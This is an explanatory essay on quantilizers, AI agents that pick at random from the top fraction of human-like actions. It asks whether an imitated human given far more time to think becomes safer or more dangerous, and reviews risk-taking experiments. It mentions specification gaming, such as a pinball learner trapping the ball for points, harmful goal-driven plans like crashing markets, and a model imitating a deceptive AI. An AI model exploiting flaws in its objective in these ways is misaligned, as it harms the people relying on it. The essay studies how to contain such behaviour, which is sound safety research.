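# Whether more time to think makes an imitated human more cautious or more radical

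## Quantilizers, imitated humans and what extra thinking time means

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that aims to do well at a task without doing as well as it can. It starts from a list of actions that its designers trust, ranks them by how well each would serve the task, and picks at random from the best few per cent. The list usually comes from human behaviour and holds the actions a person might take in the machine's place, with the probability of each. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

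Most of a quantilizer's safety comes from the person whose actions it chooses from. Some proposals use an ordinary person, while others use an imaginary one who has far more time to think before each action than anyone really has. The extra time might help that person spot a disastrous plan and drop it, but it might also lead them to a disastrous plan that nobody in a hurry would have found.

### Why not pick the best action?

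Economists and AI researchers often model a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer. Its utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score. But whoever writes the utility function will leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a machine tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

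Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a smaller case. A program learning video pinball by trial and error ended up trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. This earned points but isn't what people normally mean by playing pinball.

The harder a machine searches, the more likely it is to find an action like this, because actions that exploit a gap in the score tend to score very high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a heap of apples with a single rotten one. Picking an apple at random is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing from only bad apples.

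### How a quantilizer picks

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a base distribution D, the trusted distribution over actions, which gives each possible action a its probability D(a).
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions collected so far hold a fraction q of the total probability. If the last action straddles the line, keep only the part of it that fits.
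4. Draw one action at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

When q = 1, the machine discards no actions, so it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the machine becomes a maximizer limited to actions the human might have taken.

Suppose a city wants a plan to cut its electricity use next month, and a plan's score depends only on how much electricity it saves. This example uses invented figures and sets q = 0.1.

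| Plan, from most electricity saved to least | Human | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a substation | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Pay factories to close for a week | 7.9% | 79% | 0% |
| Raise the evening price | 12% | 20% | 0% |
| Run a publicity campaign | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Do nothing and hope for mild weather | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The maximizer disables the substation every time. The quantilizer disables it one time in a hundred, which is 1/q = 10 times as often as the human. This is the largest increase possible, because step 4 divides the surviving probabilities by q to make them add up to one again, so no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q.

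Taylor's bound on harm has a short proof. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, and assume only that harm is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of c(a) times its probability of choosing a. Each of those probabilities is at most D(a)/q, where D is the base distribution, so the sum is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D. That limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound is attractive because the designer never has to specify c, so it covers harms that nobody thought to write down.

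This applies to catastrophes, meaning actions whose harm is vast and irreversible, if c is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. Expected harm is then the probability of catastrophe. If the human would take a catastrophic action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten thousand. It reaches that ceiling only if every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%. If catastrophic actions score badly, the ranking excludes them and the quantilizer is safer than the human.

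### Where the bound gives out

The one-in-ten-thousand risk is for a single choice. A machine that makes ten thousand independent choices at that risk has about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, compared with about 1% for the human making the same number. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with cases where ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

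A guarantee about overall performance, and not only about harm, needs a further condition. Carey proved that quantilization gives the best such guarantee when there is a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, human behaviour may look fine on average only because some low-scoring actions are valuable enough to make up for damaging ones. A quantilizer discards the low-scoring actions and keeps the damaging ones. The guarantee about catastrophe avoids this problem because it does not count good deeds.

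Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks: getting a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers did better in all three, by the designer's real standard, than a machine that maximized the faulty score. Their results against plain imitation were weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. At hopping, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation and the less selective ones barely improved on it, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantees applied only to pinball. These are toy problems, but the results fit the suspicion that much of the benefit comes from copying people, and rather less from the selection.

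It is also not settled how to build a quantilizer. The crude method is to train a model to predict what people do, sample from it many times, score the samples and pick from the top. It is less clear whether the guarantee would hold for the result, and in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant still called training a quantilizer an open problem. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass its restraint on to improved versions of itself or to new agents it builds.

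### Why put a human at the base?

The bound multiplies the risk already in the base distribution, so that risk must be low. Nobody knows how to write a safe base distribution by hand, but one could be learned from human behavior, since people leave a great deal of data behind and very rarely do anything catastrophic.

Imitating people is also an older idea than quantilizing them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, defines a machine that outputs the behaviour closest to what some reference human would do. He sees it as attractive because ordinary machine learning from examples can already aim at this target, and because the target may rule out bad goal-driven behaviour that the reference human would plainly not show. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, calls such a machine a copycat and says its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to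 take over the world unless its user would.

A quantilizer keeps a weaker form of this protection, since it can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. MIRI uses the example of a machine whose task is to reduce cancer. One way to get fewer cases is to make some other fatal illness more common, and a badly written utility function might score that plan very highly. Hardly any human would choose it, though, so it has almost no probability in the base distribution and stays rare after selection. The protection here depends on people finding the plan bizarre.

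In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) consider six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, and reject them all. History lends their general case some support, since no human has ever gained total control over the rest, but it only covers people who had far less than a thousand years to plan.

Christiano himself thinks the copycat is seriously flawed, because a machine that cannot copy a person exactly may not resemble them in the way one hopes. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but when it fails, its failures look just like the person's. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. Everyone would prefer that it stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but the person never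 does that. The problem can only get worse when nobody has observed the person being copied.

### Why give the human more time?

One reason is speed. *Against mimicry* specifies what a person would do "in the AI's situation" by having the user operate the machine by remote control. This works well enough when the machine acts at a human pace, but no operator could keep up with a machine that makes a thousand decisions a second. One has to imagine that the clock stops between actions while the person thinks. At an hour of thought per decision, one day of the machine's operation would take 86.4 million hours of human thought, or nearly ten thousand years.

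The other reason is that some tasks are too hard to do on the spot. Someone asked for an immediate proof of a hard theorem, or for a new drug, will give a poor answer, and even the top 1% of such answers are not much use. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers out of models trained on human text, is pessimistic about making up the difference by selection. A single sample from a model of a good person is about as safe as that person and no more capable. A smaller q brings more capability, but it loosens the safety bound and takes a lot of computing, because a machine needs about a hundred samples to find one in the top 1%.

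Another option is to leave q alone and improve the human. In the post, this means asking the model for a good person who is also extremely capable. This carries its own danger, since a brilliant and well-meaning biologist may invent something wonderful that also makes an engineered pandemic more likely. Extra time to think is a similar upgrade, but it can start with a particular person whom one has reason to trust. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a survey of open research problems, suggest that a machine could aim at whatever a trusted person would have done in its place, "given some time to think about it". They choose this target because writing down a fully aligned goal by hand looks impossibly difficult, and asking a human is the natural fallback. If the machine hits the target, they argue, the outcome should be no worse than if the trusted human had the machine's abilities.

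"Some time" could be an afternoon. Others in the field would have simulated researchers work on a problem for what is, from the researchers' point of view, a very long time. Here, "the slowed-down human" means any imitated human with far more time before each action than a real person has.

### How much time, and what kind?

People who disagree about the slowed-down human are often imagining different things, most plainly different amounts of time. A few extra seconds let someone reread the question and take back a first impulse. Psychologists study this range with time pressure, where people must answer before a deadline, and time delay, where they may not answer until a set time has passed. With a few days, a person can sleep on a decision, calm down, or mention it to a friend. Years are long enough to learn a profession or abandon a religion. Nobody has observed a person thinking for millennia,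 and drawing conclusions from shorter periods requires a large extrapolation, since a thousand years is roughly three billion times as long as ten seconds.

Whether a person thinks alone or in a group also matters. Someone thinking alone has nobody to point out a mistake in an argument, and may build on it for a long time. A group can catch the mistake, but it can also talk itself into things that no member would have done alone, so it is not necessarily safer.

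The effect of extra time also depends on whether the person can get new information. Someone in a sealed room can only work with what they already know. They may notice that two of their beliefs conflict, or work out a consequence they had missed, but they cannot learn by thinking alone that the steel in a particular bridge is weak. With a library, a laboratory or the results of earlier actions, the same person can also use the time to learn new facts. If they then act differently, it is hard to say whether the thinking or the learning was responsible.

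Whether the imagined person remembers earlier decisions deserves more attention than it gets. The machine discussed earlier, which runs for a day on nearly ten thousand years of human thought, uses the same total thinking time either way. If the person starts afresh for each decision, they never think for more than an hour. If they remember everything, the last decision of the day comes from someone who has been thinking for nearly ten thousand years. Value drift, a change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed at the start, is a minor worry in the first case and perhaps the main worry in the second.

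### Cautious and radical

People who worry that long thought makes a person radical may mean any of several things.

- Harmful: the action leaves people worse off.
- Unusual: few people would take it, so it has a low probability in an ordinary base distribution.
- High-impact: it changes a great deal, for better or worse.
- Risky: its possible results lie far apart, and nobody can tell in advance which will come about.

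Actions are often harmful, risky, unusual or high-impact without being all four. Driving home drunk is harmful and risky, but sadly not very unusual. Vaccinating every child in a country with a well-tried vaccine has an enormous impact, but it is routine, beneficial and fairly predictable. Betting a week's wages on a horse is risky, but it matters to almost nobody else.

An officer who refuses an order to fire on a crowd may change the course of a revolution. Most officers in that army would have obeyed, but refusing is the least harmful thing the officer could do. A study that counts departures from normal behaviour would still classify the officer as an extremist. Refusing to act is not always safe, though. An engineer who is still weighing the options when a dam breaks has caused great harm by not acting.

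Here, a person becomes more cautious by giving less probability to harmful actions, especially catastrophic ones, and more radical by giving more probability to plans that are both unusual and high in impact, whether good or bad. A person can become both. Somebody might spend ten years thinking about a class of weapons, conclude that nobody should have them, and devote the rest of their life to a worldwide ban. That person has become more radical and quite possibly more cautious. For a quantilizer, the narrower worry is that a person comes to regard some drastic and harmful plan as reasonable, so that the plan is no longer rare in the base distribution.

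### Fast thinking, slow thinking and the tail

Most experiments on thinking time assume dual-process theory, a psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of reaching a judgement and a slow, effortful one. A deadline leaves them mostly with the fast one, while a delay gives them a chance to correct it with the slow one. The theory doesn't imply that the slow judgement is kinder or safer. It also concerns only the first seconds and minutes of thought, so it is little help in predicting what a second century of thinking would add.

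Another limitation is that experiments usually report what people typically do, such as the average gamble or the share who cooperate. A quantilizer's bound on catastrophe depends on the far tail of the distribution, the handful of choices in a million that would be disastrous. The tail can move in the opposite direction from the typical choice.

Suppose a woman with one minute to decide picks a careless but harmless plan half the time and a catastrophic one once in a million. With a year to decide, she almost never picks the careless plan, and her choices are better on average by any everyday standard. She would seem more careful to anyone who knew her, but she now picks the catastrophic plan once in ten thousand times. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the ceiling on the chance of catastrophe therefore rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. If her rate ever reached one in a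 hundred, the ceiling would be 100%, and the bound would no longer limit the risk.

Researchers who watched her make a thousand choices under each condition would most likely see a clear improvement in the year-long condition and no catastrophe in either. Even at the higher catastrophe rate, they would need to watch about thirty thousand choices for a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe.

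## A model of how extra time changes the chance of catastrophe

A catastrophe rate of one in a million is too low to measure by watching people choose, but a simple model can show how extra time might change it. The model weighs the effect of searching for more plans against the effect of checking a favourite one. It is only an illustration with invented figures, so it cannot be used to estimate how dangerous a human with more time to think would be, but it helps show what the answer depends on.

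### Searching for plans

Suppose each plan that comes to mind has the same small chance p of being catastrophic, independently of the others. A person in a hurry takes the first plan they think of, so their catastrophe rate is p. A person with more time thinks of n plans and takes their favourite. The chance that at least one of those plans is catastrophic is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is never more than np. The person can only choose from the plans they thought of, so their catastrophe rate is also at most np. If p is one in a million and n is 1,000, that rate is at most one in a thousand.

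The rate gets that high only if catastrophic plans always look best. If they look neither better nor worse than other plans, the favourite is as likely to be catastrophic as any other plan, and the rate stays at p however long the search goes on. If they always look worst, a longer search lowers the rate. So the danger comes from catastrophic plans that look attractive. Some probably exist, because a plan that changes a great deal at once can look better than a modest one and also be harder to undo.

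A long search makes such a plan more likely only if the plan looks very attractive. Let x be a plan's rank by how good it looks among all the plans that might come to mind, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies machines that draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, uses the standard formula, in which taking the best of n draws multiplies the probability at rank x by n·x^(n−1). With 1,000 draws, a plan that looks better than 99.9% of the others becomes about 370 times as likely. One that looks better than 99% of them becomes about 23 times less likely, because something better nearly always turns up. The break-even point is about 99.3%.

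The benefits of searching grow slowly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses the same procedure using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Taking the best of n plans moves the distribution by at most log n, and the average gain in true quality can grow no faster than the square root of that distance. Going from a thousand plans to a million therefore raises the upper bound on the gain by about 40%, but raises the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe a thousandfold. These are only upper bounds, but they suggest that a very long search needs good checks to be worth the risk.

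### Checking the favourite

Now suppose the person checks their favourite plan k times before acting and drops it if any check finds a catastrophic flaw. If each check independently finds the flaw with probability d, a catastrophic plan passes all k checks with probability (1 − d)^k. In the worst case, where catastrophic plans always look best, the overall chance of catastrophe is about np(1 − d)^k.

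With n = 1,000, d = 0.5 and k = 10, searching raises the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. Ten checks then divide it by 1,024, bringing it back to just under one in a million.

If the person keeps thinking, the extra checks start to outweigh the extra plans. Doubling the number of plans only doubles the risk, while doubling the number of checks divides it by more than a million. On these assumptions, the risk falls almost to zero if the person thinks for long enough.

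That conclusion depends on the person being able, in principle, to recognise every catastrophic plan. The table compares this case with one in which 10% of catastrophic plans have a flaw the person will never see. Both cases have one check for every hundred plans, and the table includes the quantilizer's ceiling for the second.

| Plans | Checks | Rate if all flaws are detectable | Rate if 10% are undetectable | Quantilizer's ceiling, q = 0.01 |
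|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 in 520 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

If some catastrophic plans are undetectable, more thinking makes the person steadily more dangerous, because the extra searching keeps finding more of these plans and the extra checks can't catch them. A person who considers a thousand plans is no more dangerous than someone in a hurry only if at most one in every thousand catastrophic plans is undetectable.

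A flaw may be undetectable because it depends on a fact the person cannot learn, or because the person sees the harm but has come to think it justified. Someone who believes that a war would be for the best can check their war plan a hundred times and approve it every time. In the example with ten checks, about 99% of the catastrophic plans that survive have undetectable flaws, so the person who acts on one will usually be quite sure that it is fine.

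### Flaws that are merely hard to see

Dividing flaws into detectable and undetectable is crude, since many are detectable but very hard to spot. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in language models that make many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. A model succeeds on a problem if any of its attempts is right. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, just as (1 − d)^k does. The average over all the problems can shrink far more slowly, because the model keeps failing a few very hard problems long after it has solved the rest.

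Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the speed depends on how common nearly invisible flaws are. In the model here, suppose d varies from one catastrophic plan to another, with a probability density proportional to d^(b−1) near zero. A smaller b means that more flaws are nearly invisible. After many checks, the average chance of missing a flaw shrinks in proportion to k^(−b).

If every value of d between 0 and 1 is equally common, b is 1 and the average chance of missing a flaw is 1/(k + 1). Ten checks then divide the risk by 11 instead of 1,024. The worst-case rate for the person who considers a thousand plans is one in 11,000, nearly the same as when 10% of flaws are undetectable.

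When plans and checks increase at the same pace, b = 1 is also the dividing line between the two effects. If b is above 1, checking eventually outweighs searching and long thought makes the person safer, while if b is below 1, searching outweighs checking. Nobody has measured b for human plans, and doing so would be hard. Schaeffer and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their mathematics problems, because a model that fails a problem in every sampled attempt might solve it one time in a million or never. They addressed this by fitting a curve to the whole distribution of success rates, but there is hardly any data on human catastrophes to fit.

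### Checks that repeat the same mistake

The formula also treats ten checks as ten independent chances to notice a flaw. In practice, someone who misses a flaw on one reading of a plan will often miss it on the next for the same reason. Engineers who estimate the risk of human error have long allowed for this. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe an established method that adjusts the chance of failure at one action according to the action before it, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete.

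Even moderate-looking dependence between checks makes repeated checking much less effective. Suppose the first check misses a flaw half the time, and every check that follows a miss has a 75% chance of missing it again. Ten checks then divide the risk by about 27, compared with 1,024 if the checks were independent. With complete dependence, ten checks reduce the risk no more than one does.

Backup equipment has a similar weakness. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, found from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. A common-cause failure disables several components for the same reason, so it can disable the backups too. Some analysts of human error set a minimum for the combined probability that a whole string of human actions fails, because they distrust the tiny numbers that come from multiplying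 many small probabilities. They go below that minimum only with a specific justification. The same caution seems right for a slowed-down human, whose hundredth check is unlikely to be as good as the formula implies.

Forgetting may help keep checks independent. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment in which Stroop had people rank a set of weights repeatedly. The weights looked identical, so people could not remember their earlier rankings. Averaging many rankings by one person improved accuracy as much as averaging rankings by different people.

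People do worse when they guess a quantity, such as the number of objects in a container. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging many such guesses from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two from different people. Leaving more time between one person's guesses helped somewhat.

These results suggest that a second person may help more than another century of rereading by the first. However, they come from judgments of weights and quantities, which are very different from judging whether a plan would end in disaster. The results also suggest that it could be useful to have the imitated human start afresh for each check, since that person couldn't simply remember having approved the plan. Starting afresh would not help with a flaw in the person's values, which would be the same every time.

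### One person in a thousand

Everyone has been alike in the model so far, but extra time may affect people very differently. Suppose that everyone starts with a catastrophe rate of one in a million. After thinking for a long time, 999 people in every 1,000 are ten times safer, at one in ten million. The remaining person has reasoned their way to a terrible conclusion and has a rate of 1%.

Although almost everybody has become more cautious, the average rate is now about one in 100,000, ten times higher than at the start, and that one person accounts for 99% of it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws on the whole group is therefore less safe, with its ceiling rising from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

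An experiment would probably miss this, because a random sample of 200 people has an 82% chance of leaving the dangerous person out.

Choosing one trusted person to imitate doesn't remove the problem, because the designer can't be certain how that person would respond to a thousand years of thought. If there is one chance in a thousand that they would end up like the dangerous person, averaging over what the designer thinks possible gives the same result. Knowing the person well may lower that chance, but the designer knows only how the person behaves after an ordinary amount of thought.

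### When a person's search feeds a quantilizer

Searching for a favourite plan is much like quantilizing. Someone who picks their favourite of n plans is at most n times as likely to choose any given plan as they would be if they took the first one. For a quantilizer, the limit is 1/q. If the quantilizer's base distribution comes from a person who has already searched, the limits multiply to n/q.

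A quantilizer with q = 0.01, applied to an imitated human who considers a thousand plans, can make a plan up to 100,000 times as likely as it would be for the same person in a hurry. A quantilizer applied directly to the hurried person would need q = 0.00001 to do the same. If p is one in a million and nobody checks anything, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten.

A plan gets the full multiplication only if it both appeals to the person and scores well with the machine. The person ranks plans by everything they care about, while the machine ranks them only by what its designers managed to write down. A plan to make money by crashing the stock market might score very well with the machine, but most people would dislike it, so their searching makes it rarer before the machine starts to select. The worrying plans are those that a thoughtful person would find wonderful and that also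 score very well with the machine.

The prompt a designer uses to request the imitated person can weaken the guarantee further. Carey points out that models that generate human-like text can be viewed as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Selecting only text that opens like the prompt can multiply the probability of any such text by at most 1/q. If one document in a billion opens that way, some text could become up to a billion times as likely. A prompt that asks what someone decided after a thousand years of thought would be very rare, so knowing that ordinary human text is mostly safe gives little assurance about the answer.

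### Power and danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a trade-off between power and safety. A machine that copies a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because hardly anyone does either. Anything that makes the machine more likely to solve such problems also moves it further from the behaviour that people had reason to trust.

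If a model imitating the post's brilliant biologist is sampled enough times, it may portray a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or the same biologist having the best insight of their life. It may also portray a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Extra thinking time is most like the best-insight case, because the biologist stays the same person and gets more chances to have that insight. But a model with no examples of anyone thinking for that long might still produce something inhuman instead.

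One reader replied that the hope is for a quantilizer to be safer than a machine that wasn't built from human behaviour, at least when the behaviour is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. Nobody, the reader said, expects it to be safer than the model it samples from. This seems right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants the machine to do something that people almost never manage.

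The same reader thought the statistical trade-off rather unimportant compared with the risk that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. The model partly supports this. In the example with 10% undetectable flaws, the person's long search made catastrophe a hundred times more likely before any quantilizer was applied.

Another reader suggested improving the machine gradually, by having it keep producing the work of a "pretty good" biologist and train on its own output, so that the standard for "pretty good" slowly rose. The post's author thought this might be better than asking for a superhuman biologist outright, but did not find it very comforting, because small steps could still lead from an average human to a dangerous machine. A person who thinks for a thousand years also changes in small steps, and each might seem reasonable to that person.

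The argument that power brings danger is most convincing for searching. Suppose a cure for some disease and a catastrophe each have a one-in-a-million chance of being the first plan to come to mind. If both always look best when they turn up, searching a thousand plans makes each about a thousand times as likely. Ten good checks then bring the catastrophe back to about one in a million but leave the cure at one in a thousand, as long as the person doesn't reject it by mistake. Making q smaller adds selection but no checking, so extra time is the better way to gain power if the person's checks are good enough.

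### Whether extra time narrows the choice

A quantilizer needs a range of actions to choose from, and a single human may not provide one. A machine that could predict a person very well might assign almost all the probability to one action. The base distribution would then contain little else, and the quantilizer would just copy the person.

One response is that people pass over most plans by accident. Someone who took the train might as easily have driven, but driving never crossed their mind. A designer could recover some of these alternatives by asking what the person would have done in slightly different circumstances, such as after hearing a random word or seeing the options in another order. This works poorly when the changed circumstance is relevant to the decision. For example, changing the temperature of the room is a poor way to vary someone's decision about whether to wear a jacket,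 because they ought to consider the temperature.

If people do pass over most plans by accident, extra time should make their choices less varied. Suppose a person has a hundred possible plans, each equally likely to come to mind, and always prefers the same one if they think of it. If they act on the first plan that comes to mind, they choose that favourite 1% of the time. If a thousand plans come to mind first, counting repeats, they choose it 99.996% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that drew on these later choices would still take the favourite in at least 99.5% of cases, however it ranked the plans.

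This changes what the 1/q ceiling means. Suppose the designer thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the person's settled favourite is catastrophic. Multiplying that by the ceiling of 100 would give one in 100, but the quantilizer can't make an almost certain choice a hundred times more likely. Its choice will nearly always be harmless if the favourite is harmless, and catastrophic if the favourite is catastrophic. The designer's overall risk therefore stays close to one in 10,000, provided that the few remaining alternatives aren't especially dangerous. But the quantilizer also has hardly anything to select from, so it is barely more capable than an imitator.

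The narrowing depends on the person running out of new plans. Later ideas tend to be more unusual, and someone who keeps having them may keep changing which plan they prefer. Two copies of the same person could then favour very different plans after a thousand years because of what each happened to think about in the first week.

### Many ordinary actions

A machine can do something extraordinary through a long series of ordinary actions. If one investor in ten buys a few shares in a city's water company on any given day, a machine that does the same on one day is not unusual. But if it bought shares every day for years, it might end up controlling the city's water. An investor who decided independently each morning would have a 1 in 10^100 chance of buying shares on every one of the first hundred days.

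Small probabilities like this are not alarming in themselves. Any particular record of a hundred coin flips is also extremely unlikely, and almost all such records are harmless. The danger comes from selecting every action in the same direction.

Two decisions are enough to show the difference. Suppose q is one in eight, and harm follows only if both actions come from the top eighth of what a human might do. A human who chose independently each time would choose two such actions once in 64 attempts, on average. A machine that quantilizes each action separately does so every time, which is 64 times as often. If it instead quantilizes complete two-step plans, it does so at most eight times as often as the human.

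With ten decisions and q = 0.01, quantilizing each one separately raises the ceiling to 100^10, or 10^20, times the human rate, which offers no protection. The guarantee still holds if each action does its own harm and the harms add up. But the steps of a long plan usually depend on one another, and ten purchases that are harmless alone may contribute to harm only when combined with an eleventh.

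A quantilizer that selects among complete plans avoids this problem, but it needs a base distribution of complete plans. This is one argument for giving the imitated human more time, because somebody in a hurry can't work out a year of decisions in advance. But the extra time could be harmful if the person spends it on each step separately. They might search through a thousand options every day and choose one that looks ordinary, yet the whole series could be something that nobody in a hurry would have done. Checking each step would not help, because no single step is wrong. To catch the problem, the person has to remember the earlier steps and ask where they are leading, and a person who can do that can also pursue a long plan on purpose.

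Repetition also affects the risk from the one dangerous person in a thousand. If a machine picks a new person from that group to imitate for each of 10,000 decisions, without quantilizing, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If it picks one person at the start and imitates them for every decision, the chance is about 0.2%, because it probably won't pick the dangerous one, though a catastrophe is almost certain if it does.

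## Experiments on time and financial risk-taking

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people gamble small sums when they have little or plenty of time to decide. Gambles are convenient for studying caution because the experimenter sets the odds and so knows exactly how risky each choice is.

Many of these experiments test a prediction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The theory says that people tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses. Someone might take a sure $5 over a coin flip for $10 or nothing, but the same person might choose a coin flip to lose $10 or nothing over a sure loss of $5. Kahneman attributes both tendencies to fast, automatic thinking. If he is right, time pressure should strengthen them, while extra time should make people bolder with gains and more cautious with losses.

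### Seven seconds to answer, or a wait

*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments that tested this prediction with about 1,700 people. The American participants came from a general-population panel and answered online, while the Swedish and Austrian participants were students in a laboratory. Everyone chose several times between a sure amount and a coin flip, first for gains and then for losses. In Sweden, for example, the coin flip paid 100 kronor or nothing, and the sure amount ranged from 35 to 50 kronor.

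The researchers randomly assigned people either to answer within 7 seconds or to wait before answering. The wait was 7 seconds in Sweden and the United States and 20 seconds in Austria. The table gives the share of choices in which people took the gamble.

| Experiment | People | Gains, hurried | Gains, after a wait | Losses, hurried | Losses, after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 200 | 64.6% | 73.0% | 43.3% | 34.7% |
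| United States | 583 | 69.0% | 78.8% | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| Austria, first | 320 | 45.3% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Austria, second | 606, including 202 with no time rule | 59.5% | 59.4% | 45.3% | 39.5% |
| All four | about 1,700 | 60.8% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Overall, people who waited gambled 6.5 percentage points more often on gains and 7.7 points less often on losses. Both effects are small, at a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. The loss result is more robust because it was statistically significant in every experiment. The gain result was clear in the United States, borderline in Sweden and the first Austrian experiment, and absent in the second Austrian experiment.

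Hurried people also contradicted themselves more often. Between 17% and 29% of them gave inconsistent answers, compared with 3% to 15% of those who waited. Random answers pull any gambling rate towards 50%, which can look like a change in attitude to risk, so Kirchler and colleagues fitted a model that estimates attitude and randomness separately. On their estimates, a coin flip to win $10 or nothing was worth about $4.58 to a hurried person and $4.72 to one who had waited. A coin flip to lose $10 or nothing was as bad as a sure loss of about $4.06 to a hurried person and $4.42 to one who had waited. The average outcome is a gain of $5 in the first case and a loss of $5 in the second, so waiting moved people's valuations closer to the average in both, which matches the prediction. When the researchers analysed each experiment separately, the change in attitude was significant for losses in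 all four but for gains in only one.

The drop in randomness may matter more for a quantilizer than the change in attitude to risk. In the model, a person picks an option worth Δ dollars less than the alternative with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/ξ)), where ξ measures randomness. For gains, ξ was about 0.89 when people chose in a hurry and 0.62 after a wait, which implies that waiting cuts the chance of a $3 mistake from 3.3% to 0.8%. If the same formula held for a $10 mistake, the chance would fall from about one in 80,000 to about one in 9 million. A short pause might therefore remove many rare blunders from a base distribution. But nobody tested the formula on mistakes that large, and it covers only slips, not harmful plans that someone prefers.

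### Adding time is not the reverse of taking it away

The second Austrian experiment had a third group, who could answer whenever they liked. They gambled 45.4% of the time when facing losses, almost exactly as often as the hurried group. Hurrying made no visible difference, so the gap in the table came from the people who had to wait.

On gains, the group with no time rule gambled 64.1% of the time, more than either of the other groups. People who had to wait gambled less than this group on both gains and losses. That looks like greater caution, which doesn't fit the prediction that extra time weakens both tendencies.

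This comparison comes closest to the slowed-down human, who gets more time than people normally take. But it's a single experiment with about 200 people in each group, and the difference on gains was only modestly significant (p = 0.04). The wait also made no clear difference to gambles that could end in a gain or a loss, such as a coin flip to win €8 or lose €4.

The wait does seem to have made people think. In a separate task, people could draw a jellybean from a large bowl with more winning beans or from a small bowl with better odds. The large bowl was chosen by 34% of the hurried group and 28% of the group with no time rule, but only 18% of those who had to wait.

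Most other experiments have no waiting group. They compare a tight deadline with a loose one or none, so they measure the effect of having less time than usual. The Austrian loss result is a reason not to assume that extra time has the opposite effect.

### Where the experiments disagree

Some of the best support for the prediction comes from experiments on framing, in which researchers describe the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017) found in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* that the description swayed people more when they had to hurry.

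Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, report a much larger effect. In one of their problems, a student started with 60 yuan and could either keep 15 for certain or gamble on a 25% chance of keeping all 60. The screen described the sure option either as keeping 15 yuan or as losing 45. With a one-second limit, the 26 students gambled 11% of the time when the sure option was described as keeping money and 85% of the time when it was described as losing money. Without a limit, the figures were 36% and 49%.

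The size of this effect is questionable. The students played for points, and the hurried condition also came with different instructions and less feedback. The 49% also doesn't seem to match rates given elsewhere in the paper. For the same unhurried choices, students gambled 69% of the time when the sure loss was on the left of the screen and 57% when it was on the right. Each layout appeared equally often, so the overall rate should be about 63%.

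In Gong and colleagues' second experiment, with 24 students, one option appeared half a second before the other, and haste no longer had a statistically significant effect on framing overall. The order of the options mattered more. Hurried students facing a loss gambled 71% of the time when the gamble appeared first and 53% when the sure loss did. Part of the reason may be that a deadline stops people from reading. Eye-tracking in the first experiment showed that students with one second glanced at the two options about five times in all, mostly at the sure one, whereas unhurried students glanced nearly ten times and looked more at the gamble.

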